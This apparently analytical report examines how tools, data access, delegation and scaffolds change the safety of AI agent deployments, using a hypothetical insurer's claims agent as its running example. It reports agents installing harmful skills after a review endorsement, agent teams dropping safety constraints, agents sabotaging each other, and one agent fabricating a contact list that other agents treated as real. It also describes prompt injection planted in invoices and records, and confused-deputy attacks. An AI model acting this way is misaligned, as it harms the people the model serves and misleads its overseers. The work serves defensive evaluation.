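A closure computed from the skills alone would be identical in every row. It would correctly show that the harm was possible, but not whether it would happen almost never or almost always. Upstream tests of the model can help estimate how often, though their results may not hold after an upgrade. In this experiment, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and changing nothing else would have raised the rate about elevenfold. Because the environments were mock ones, it would be unwise to apply any of these percentages to a real product.

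A tool can also change how an agent uses abilities it already has. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues asked agents running on five models to install a harmful skill. The agents, which could install skills in both conditions, installed it in 1.1% of runs on average without an endorsement, but in 83.9% when a separate review skill had first endorsed it. An insurer might see a similar effect if it added a fraud-screening tool to make its claims agent safer. A report of "no concerns found" could lead the agent to pay a claim that it would otherwise have questioned.

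These experiments used combinations that researchers had designed, whereas Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched for dangerous combinations in tools that developers had already published. Their system, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to read each tool's code and identify what the tool takes in and what it can affect. It then checks, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could feed or enable the second. Checking every pair is practical because most servers have fewer than ten tools, and so at most 72 pairs. The system links the pairs into chains of up to four tools and reports the chains that appear to allow harm.

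SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of security flaws across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and 8,422 of the reports (31%) involved a chain of tools. To see how many were real, the researchers took a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tried to reproduce every report in an isolated environment. They confirmed 19 of the 20 chain reports and 105 of the 130 single-tool reports. They then ran the last tool of each confirmed chain by itself, and it did not produce the harmful effect in any of the 19 cases, so testing that tool alone would have missed the problem.

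In one case, a tool blocks dangerous commands by checking their wording, but the check does not cover the contents of files saved by another tool on the same server. An attacker can therefore use the second tool to get around the protection in the first. In another case, browser tools for visiting pages, clicking and uploading could together send a private file to an outsider. Their maker at first considered a report of the problem outside the project's security scope, then changed how uploads worked about two weeks later. When no single tool is at fault, it may be unclear who should fix the problem.

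The 31% is a share of the system's reports and does not measure how common such flaws are. Nine of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain, which is the closest the study comes to measuring prevalence. That is probably an underestimate, because the researchers confirmed eight more chains in the same sample when they switched off some of the system's filters. The 19 out of 20 is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because servers with 50 or more tools produced 30.9% of all chain reports but none of the 20 the researchers checked.

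*ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports a much higher share of flaws involving several tools than SCAN-MCP does. It found 365 flaws across 19 of 20 agent applications, and 82.74% of the flaws needed more than one tool. The two shares are not comparable, because ChainFuzzer was built specifically to find chains. Both searches show that such flaws are common enough for an automated system to find many of them.

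SCAN-MCP examined only chains within a single server. The claims agent would probably get its email tool, records search and photograph service from different places, and the study did not look for combinations of that kind. The dangerous combinations it did confirm reached the public even though each server's developer chose the tools and could have tested them together. An upstream evaluator is in a worse position because it does not have the list of tools.

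### The same tools over different data

Rule 2 for the claims agent holds because customer records are private. If the insurer pointed the same search tool at its published policy documents, the rule would no longer apply, and the closure of {E, R, M} would be {E, R, M, I}, which does not include disclosure. The model and tools would be the same in both cases, so an assessment of a configuration needs to count access to data as a separate ingredient, in addition to the tools.

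Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with two agents. One reads public documents, looks up product information and posts a summary to a messaging service, which is harmless. The other starts the same way but then queries employees' salaries, so anything it sends afterward might reveal them. It is not always possible to tell in advance whether a session will involve sensitive data. A file reader with permission to open confidential documents may open only public ones today and a highly restricted one tomorrow. The insurer's risk can also change from one claim to the next under the same configuration. A claim for a burst pipe may bring up little more than an address, while a claim about an injured visitor may bring up medical reports.

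The amount of data within reach matters as well, because a malicious email can expose only the records that the search tool can open.

Data can also combine to create new risks, as tools can. A customer's address and holiday dates are not very sensitive separately, but a burglar who has both knows when the house will be empty. Schneider and colleagues propose rating a session by the most sensitive item the agent has opened. That catches the salary query but would miss the burglary risk, because neither item has a high rating.

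Finally, private records may contain text from outsiders. Customers write their own descriptions of what happened, and the insurer keeps them for years, so an agent handling a new claim could read instructions that someone planted in an old one. That calls for a fourth rule, {R} → {I}, because searching customer records also lets outsiders instruct the model. With this rule, cl({R, M}) = {R, M, P, I, D}, so the pair that looked safe now allows disclosure, even if the insurer never connects the agent to email.

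## How delegation changes what a system does

When the claims agent delegates checking an invoice to the document checker, it uses the reply to decide whether to pay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines good delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, and making roles and intentions clear. An agent can easily hand over the task without doing the rest, and two agents that each pass their own tests may then make a bad decision together.

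### From splitting the task to using the result

When a task is split between agents, a necessary check can be left out. Suppose a customer sends a plumber's invoice for a repair done a week before the policy began. The checker correctly tells the claims agent that the invoice is genuine, and the claims agent confirms that the customer has a valid policy. Neither compares the date of the repair with the start of the policy, so the insurer pays a claim it doesn't owe. This could happen even if the checker had passed every test on forged invoices and the claims agent had passed every test on looking up policies.

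The second agent may also lack information that the first one has. In Claude Code, a subagent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a task) usually begins with a fresh conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on building AI agents, describes a main agent that delegates coding through two free-text messages. In one case, the main agent left out the name of the field that held a contract. The resulting program tried three other field names and never found the contract it was supposed to review. On compliance tasks, programs affected by this kind of information loss scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest, though more information may be lost on harder tasks, where scores would be lower anyway.

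Agents that can talk to each other do not always share the information a decision depends on. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and each agent also had facts that the others lacked. Groups running on most models chose the better option in 17–36% of runs, compared with about 85% for groups running on Claude Mythos 5. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

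A fixed form can prevent some of these losses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights in plain text. The booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request were a form with an empty box for the departure airport, the booking agent could stop and ask. The form helps only with details someone thought to include, so the insurer's form would need a box for the repair date. Companies can also pass on the whole original request, as some of those consulted by Reid and colleagues already do.

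Permissions may pass to the second agent too. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use subagents, a subagent inherits its parent's tools and workspace permissions unless someone configures it otherwise. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes subagents with their own tool access and permissions. If the document checker inherits the payment tool, instructions hidden in an invoice could lead it to pay a fraudster. Removing the tool does not fully solve this, because the checker might reply "approved, pay £950 to this account" and the claims agent might comply. Security engineers call an agent misled in this way a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at each handover and checking authority again before every sensitive action.

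Finally, the parent agent receives a result without a record of how it was produced. In Claude Code, only the subagent's last message returns to the parent. If the checker could open only the first page of an invoice but replies "invoice consistent", the claims agent cannot see that the checker did not read the rest. Handovers can also weaken conditions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examined handovers that reword a binding condition, for example by turning a missing authorisation into an optional check. With one kind of rewording, which the paper calls ownership deferral, the condition lost its force in 76.7% of cases and the receiving agent took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Agents that received the condition directly took no forbidden actions. The checker might find that the fraud team must clear an invoice before payment, but write "fraud team to review". The claims agent could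 read that as someone else's job and pay the invoice. The percentages apply to handovers altered in one way, so they do not show how often ordinary handovers lose a condition.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, one agent made up a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

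### Why teams acted less safely than single agents

An agent that noticed any of these problems could still fix it, if it saw doing so as its responsibility. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. They found that teams can be more effective but less aligned, meaning that they keep less closely to the ethical standards that developers train into their models. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then looked for the cause.

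Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the work into eight pieces and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message each other. For comparison, a single agent did the same job. The researchers used five models and ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Doing so and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, while the $1,000 limit allows only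 14 treatments. The program could not meet both goals, so its behaviour shows which one the agents prioritized. The other job was to write a news recommender, with a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. This table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, in percentage points:

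| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An upstream evaluator who had tested a team on only one task would have badly misjudged the gap on the other. The scores should be interpreted carefully, though, because a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's compromise as the standard, but a hospital with a tight budget might prefer a different one.

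The researchers' main explanation for why teams scored lower than single agents is diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams across the five models. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they account for about 84% of the gap. On the recommender task, they account for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

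Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result well but the other result poorly. Even the 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers assigned the team designs but only observed the behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels despite instructions to quote evidence for each one.

At the insurer, for example, the document checker might notice that invoices from three unrelated customers name the same bank account. If its task is only to confirm that each invoice is complete, it may do so without reporting the shared account. Deployers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, though, because an agent that freely changes other agents' work can also cause harm.

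Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. A "safety lead" was a coder with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. A "safety document" was a statement of the system's safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain over the plain team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
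| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The document and the lead together worked most reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task, even when their instructions stressed safety. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. These results all come from Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

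### Agents that serve different people

Those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same limited resource. It compared a team with one agent per person to a single coordinator serving everyone, using up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

In the first setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget. In the second, programmers' agents competed to get code tested and merged before a release. In the third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where each new booking displaced a routine one. Agents in these teams could message each other. For the first two settings, the scores below are the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who were booked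 in time and whose displaced patient was rebooked.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged meals and trips for groups in which one person had a specific request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did. Nine of these scenarios involved safety, such as one where someone had to eat early because of medication, but most of the study measures how well agents coordinate rather than whether they behave dangerously.

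The reasons differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, teams often had the information they needed but didn't use it. When facts arrived over several calls, some agent ended up with all the facts for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book properly. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had it in context only 47–67% of the time, because agents could check out before reading their messages.

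No single remedy worked on every task. A team lead told to rank jobs by value helped with the computing budget, and teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. Putting a lead in charge of checkout made almost no difference to the group orders. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But the coordinator did not get those instructions, so this does not show that teams are better at the task.

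### Can delegation make a system safer?

People often divide work for safety, such as by having one employee approve a payment and another make it. The same idea can work for agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent with no power to act should read untrusted text and pass on a paraphrase. If the agent that reads invoices has no access to payments or customer records, a malicious invoice can do little direct harm through it. A single agent that both reads invoices and makes payments lacks that protection.

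The evidence for checking roles is less encouraging. Reviewers did not reliably help Srinivasan's teams, and in Xie and colleagues' experiment, a review skill's endorsement made agents far more willing to install a harmful skill. A second agent on a similar model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

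The case for a named coordinator is stronger, but it depends on what the coordinator can do. When Srinivasan's teams had a safety lead and a safety document, they did about as well on sepsis as a single agent told to take responsibility for safety. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.1, teams writing consulting proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent once they had an independent ethics lead. A title alone may achieve little, since naming one agent chief executive made little difference when Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game. The safety lead probably helped more than ordinary review because it could inspect and change the whole system. The insurer could give one agent the complete claim and the power to stop a payment, then test whether it uses that power.

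### When someone else runs the other agent

The insurer can make that change because it controls both agents. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by the rules that all the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under an agreed set of rules. In an open environment, no such agreement covers the agents that meet. The insurer could have agents in all three:

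| Setting | Other agent | What the insurer can test |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Its own document checker | The complete system in a sandbox |
| Federated | A repair firm's agent on a shared claims platform | The complete system if the platform arranges joint tests, otherwise its own agent with simulated partners |
| Open | A customer's personal AI assistant | Its own agent with invented counterparties |

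A counterparty, the agent on the other side of an interaction, can change the setting a system works in. For example, an insurer's system becomes more open when a customer starts using an assistant to write and argue claims. The insurer doesn't decide on this change and may not notice it.

The insurer can assemble the real system from its own agents, corrupt a reply from the checker, and see whether the claims agent catches the error. Such tests are expensive, but the insurer knows what it is testing. However, it cannot copy the repair firm's agent into its own sandbox or read that agent's instructions. If the platform offers no joint testing, the insurer has to build an imitation, and the results depend on how closely it matches the real agent.

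Unknown counterparties create a further problem, which a simple formula makes clear. The rate at which the claims agent makes wrong payments is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each w is the share of claims that involve one type of counterparty, and each f is the failure rate with that type. Simulation can estimate f for the types that the insurer thinks of. It cannot supply the shares, or the types missing from the list. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of claims with every simulated type, but on 50% with an aggressive assistant that nobody simulated. If that assistant handles just 1% of claims, the overall rate is about 0.6%, six times what the tests suggested.

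Reid and colleagues suggest using copies of the deployer's own agent as stand-ins for unknown counterparties. This takes few resources, but copies tend to behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. Different models can also handle the same conflict very differently. Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions for rewriting one program, and the agents began to sabotage each other. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An insurer that tested its agent only against copies of Mythos 5 could greatly overestimate how peacefully conflicts with other agents would end.

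Results from open environments also go out of date as new assistants appear and their users learn what works. Some counterparties may behave well during a test and exploit the agent later. Reid and colleagues conclude that the less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more it must test for what could happen rather than estimate how often it will. They advise deployers to treat unknown counterparties as untrusted, test against hostile ones and limit what their own agents can do. For example, a payment limit enforced by the bank's software applies whichever assistant the customer uses.

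## How much results change with the configuration

Several researchers have measured how much an agent's results depend on its configuration by changing the scaffold, instructions or time limit while keeping the model and tasks fixed. Some found no detectable difference, while others found that a model that mostly obeyed a rule in one setup mostly broke it in another. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different parts of the configuration and averaged over different things.

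### Capability with different scaffolds

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, usually tests them in two general-purpose scaffolds of its own. Sceptics have suggested that models would do better in Claude Code or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the companies have tuned those scaffolds to their own models. In February 2026 METR checked this by comparing time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent should succeed half the time.

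METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which uses extra model calls before each step to suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own scaffold, usually came out ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

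That is decent evidence against a large gain from the commercial scaffolds, but it isn't evidence that scaffolds make no difference. Codex and Claude Code normally have a person checking in on the work, and here they had none. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR also considered its adaptations of the two products unpolished, although quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result. And for each model, the comparison happened to use whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed to suit it better. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so an evaluator who had used the opposite pairings might have seen a gain from the commercial products.

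In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace found much larger gaps. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another, Planner-Actor-Rater, has the model plan, act and judge the answer in separate roles. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions:

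| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have named GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 or Gemini as the best model, depending on the scaffold, although some of the leads are small enough to be chance.

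The largest gap for one model is 28 points, between Opus in ReAct and Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater, but the two agents had different tools. The ReAct agent had an interactive web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. A software fault also ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater and none in ReAct, and the table excludes those attempts. If they are counted as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. The fault may have affected harder questions more often, in which case the fair figure is between 14 and 28 points.

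The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so the last two columns give a cleaner comparison. Planner-Actor-Rater was 26 points better for Haiku, about 1 point better for Opus and 11 points worse for Gemini. Starace concludes that stronger models are not necessarily less sensitive to the scaffold, since Opus had the largest overall gap. This comparison supports that conclusion less well, because the two stronger Anthropic models hardly changed. But Gemini is also a leading model, and its 11-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

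On coding tasks, the choice of scaffold affected token use more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Eight points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study could easily have missed differences that would matter to a deployer. How agents failed also depended on the scaffold, and the patterns were the same for both models. Agents failed mostly through reasoning errors in Goose, through poor checking or running out of turns in OpenHands, and through idling or running out of time in OpenCode.

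An insurer would care about both findings. If the claims agent used 5 pence of tokens per settled claim in one scaffold, a fortyfold difference would mean £2 per claim in another. Even if two agents settle the same share of claims correctly, one that idles will delay a claim, whereas one that reasons badly may pay the wrong amount.

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, covers a wider range of scaffolds, using public leaderboard results for 18 models. Many of the models ran both in one general-purpose scaffold and in a specialist scaffold made for a particular benchmark. Most specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using far more tokens. In the strongest cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On a benchmark of scientific programming, one specialist scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate.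 On GAIA, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and only about 58% of pairs of models kept their order, compared with the 50% expected if the ranking were shuffled at random.

These comparisons all depend on a single general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. A model that performs poorly when it has to act this way will look much better in almost any other scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the specialist scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to do as well on others.

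The choice of baseline explains much of why METR found little difference between scaffolds while the others found large differences. METR compared commercial scaffolds with ones that already worked well, while Starace and Gundlach and colleagues included baselines that suited some models badly. Replacing an adequate scaffold with a more polished one seems to improve scores little on tasks like METR's, but an unsuitable scaffold can lower them a great deal. An evaluator with only one scaffold cannot tell from the score whether it suits the model.

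### Safety scores and the missing answer options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks and scored 60,112 answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop with a few simple tools, a setup where a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts.

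The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided before collecting the data to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and both scaffolds met that standard. In map-reduce, the rate of safe answers fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, which is about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

The drop does not necessarily mean that map-reduce made the models' values worse. The scaffold works in three steps:

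1. The model reads the question and writes several sub-questions.
2. Separate calls to the model each answer one sub-question, without seeing the original.
3. A final call sees those answers and the original question, and gives the overall answer.

Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the first step usually dropped the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras recorded, 75 of the questions had marked options. The options reached none of the 150 calls that answered the first sub-question, 3 of the 148 that answered the second and 5 of the 125 that answered the third. The final call received the options, along with several answers written without them.

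Delegation can lose information in a similar way. If a scaffold split a claim into "Is the policy valid?" and "Is the damage covered?", neither sub-question would include the option of referring the claim to a handler.

To see how much the missing options mattered, Gringras restored them for every sub-question, on 200 bias and truthfulness questions and five models:

| Model | Safe answers out of 200: direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
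|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. The restored version also included an instruction to consider the options, which may account for part of the recovery. The test did not cover sycophancy.

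A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Safety scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. Scaffolding made almost no difference in this experiment, where every call included the full question. Out of 1,100 answers in each condition, the number of safe or correct multiple-choice answers was 772 both with and without the scaffold. For open-ended questions, it was 837 with the scaffold and 843 without.

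Question format probably mattered more than the type of scaffold because it changed the task. In the multiple-choice format, the model chose between an agreeable option and an independent one, while in the open-ended format it wrote a reply without seeing either. A ReAct loop or a critic leaves the question unchanged, so a model that could already answer it is unlikely to answer differently. Map-reduce had a larger effect partly because it turned multiple-choice questions into something closer to open-ended ones. However, some of the 19.6-point format effect may come from the scoring method, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

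Gringras also calculated that the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in safety outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, after adjusting for cost and benchmark. Both findings can be right because the share of variation a factor explains depends on what the study includes. A model may be unable to complete a programming task without a scaffold that lets it run code, but the same scaffold matters much less for a question about social stereotypes that the model can answer in one line.

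The safety study's scaffolds had no external tools, so it measured only how models answer questions, not how agents act. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus's results, the map-reduce drop was 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

### How an average near zero can hide large effects

Most of the figures from the safety study are averages over models. An average may be accurate and still describe no actual deployment. Suppose four insurers run the same claims agent on four different models, and each adds a second agent that reviews decisions. They count wrong decisions per 1,000 claims:

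| Model | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| B | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| C | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| D | 10 | 37 | +27 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Adding the reviewer makes no difference on average, but the insurer with model A cuts its errors by three quarters, and the insurer with model D goes from the best record to the worst.

The change for any model m can be written as

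dₘ = d̄ + gₘ

where d̄ is the average change and gₘ is how far that model departs from it. Here d̄ is 0 and the departures are −30, −5, +8 and +27. Their typical size, the root mean square, is √((30² + 5² + 8² + 27²) / 4), or about 21. An insurer that relied on the average to predict its own result would typically be wrong by about 21 errors per 1,000 claims, which is nearly as large as the average error rate itself. Testing a million more claims would pin the average down more precisely, but it would not make the departures any smaller.

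Sycophancy in map-reduce follows this pattern closely. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model resisted the user's opinion, on the same set of questions:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
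| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The average change is 0.4 points, but individual changes typically differ from that average by about 11.5 points. With around 500 questions per model, chance would produce a typical difference of only about 3 points. Opus was the best of the five models when answering directly, but here it is in the middle, roughly level with models it had easily outscored.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Some of them repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, and answers were more sycophantic when they did. Such details were repeated on 50.4% of questions for Opus and 25.8% for Llama, which fits the direction of their changes. But DeepSeek repeated them most often, and its score fell much less than Opus's. The analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the repeated details caused the sycophancy.

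Opposite effects on different types of question can also cancel out in an average. The critic's overall effect was under 1 point, but it raised truthfulness by 4.1 points. On the bias benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage clearly contained the answer, and raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the right response was that the passage did not contain the answer. A critic that tells an agent to watch for bias may make it less likely to draw conclusions, even justified ones. In an insurance office, a similar reviewer might catch a few doubtful claims but also send many straightforward ones to handlers.

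An average is still the right figure for a developer estimating the total effect of a new default scaffold on all its users, provided that each kind of use is weighted by how common it is. But a deployer with one model, one scaffold and one stream of claims needs the figure for its own row.

### Run-to-run variation

Even that figure is hard to obtain, because an agent can give different results when nothing has changed. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured this with a coding agent on four scientific tasks, including estimating how far galaxies' light has shifted towards red and predicting how RNA molecules fold. For each task, the agent could find and run a published specialist model.

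The researchers varied five parts of the configuration:

| Part | Settings |
|---|---|
| Information about the specialist model | 4, from nothing to a full recipe |
| Reasoning | 3, from none to reasoning kept throughout the run |
| Instructions to verify the answer | 4, from none to a ban on submitting without convincing checks |
| Time limit | 3: 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Model | 3 sizes of Qwen3.5 |

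That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. The main experiment ran each configuration five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs.

In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% on a set of astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding. These figures partly reflect the short time limits. A run counted as finished only if the agent submitted an answer in time, and an agent that needs about ten minutes will sometimes miss a ten-minute limit. But the scores of finished runs also varied. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

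The first of those percentages is also the reliability of a single run, on a scale where 1 would mean that repeated runs always agreed. For the average of n runs, reliability rises to

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one run. With ρ = 0.461, five runs give 2.305 / 2.844, or about 0.81. This fits the recommendation of Wiedmann and colleagues to use about five runs when comparing configurations. It is an average over many comparisons, so an evaluator who wants to separate two similar configurations may need far more than five.

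Run-to-run variation can make studies appear to conflict when they don't. If two teams each test the same agent once in each of two scaffolds, they may reach opposite conclusions about which scaffold is better by chance. This variation can also make the choice of configuration look more important than it is. If a team tests 50 configurations once each, it will find a large gap between the best and worst results even if all 50 are equally good.

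### Time, information and instructions

Wiedmann and colleagues tested every combination of settings and found that the effect of extra time depended on the model and on the information the agent had. With the small and medium models, a longer limit made the agent finish more often but lowered its average score, while with the large model it raised both. Agents that had information on how to load and call the specialist model finished more often and scored higher when given extra time. Agents with less information finished more often but did not score higher.

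A lower average score could be misleading, because only finished runs received a score, and a longer limit lets more weak attempts finish and count toward the average. But the pattern largely held when the researchers looked only at configurations that finished under every time limit. They suggest that an agent with neither the information nor the ability to find a good approach spends the extra minutes on a bad one.

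An upstream evaluator could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a sound test. If it gave the small model 5 minutes and then 20, it would report that more time does not improve the answers, but a deployer with the large model or better documentation would find that it does.

The amount of information had the largest effect on all three tasks where the specialist model could help, ahead of the choice of model. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect. So an evaluator cannot safely assume that the settings that matter most for one model will matter most for another.

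On the astronomy questions, access to the specialist made the agent less accurate. The general-purpose model alone answered about 97% correctly, and the specialist answered 67% correctly. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. A test of the model without the tool would have overestimated the agent's accuracy by about 28 points. The claims agent might likewise defer to a repair-cost service whose estimates are less accurate than the model's own.

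Instructions to verify the answer had the smallest effect. Even the strictest version barely changed how agents checked their work, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format. When agents instead had a tool that scored their current answer, the share of runs that compared results with a reference roughly tripled. No real deployer would have a tool with the right answer built in, but a validation set could provide some of the same feedback.

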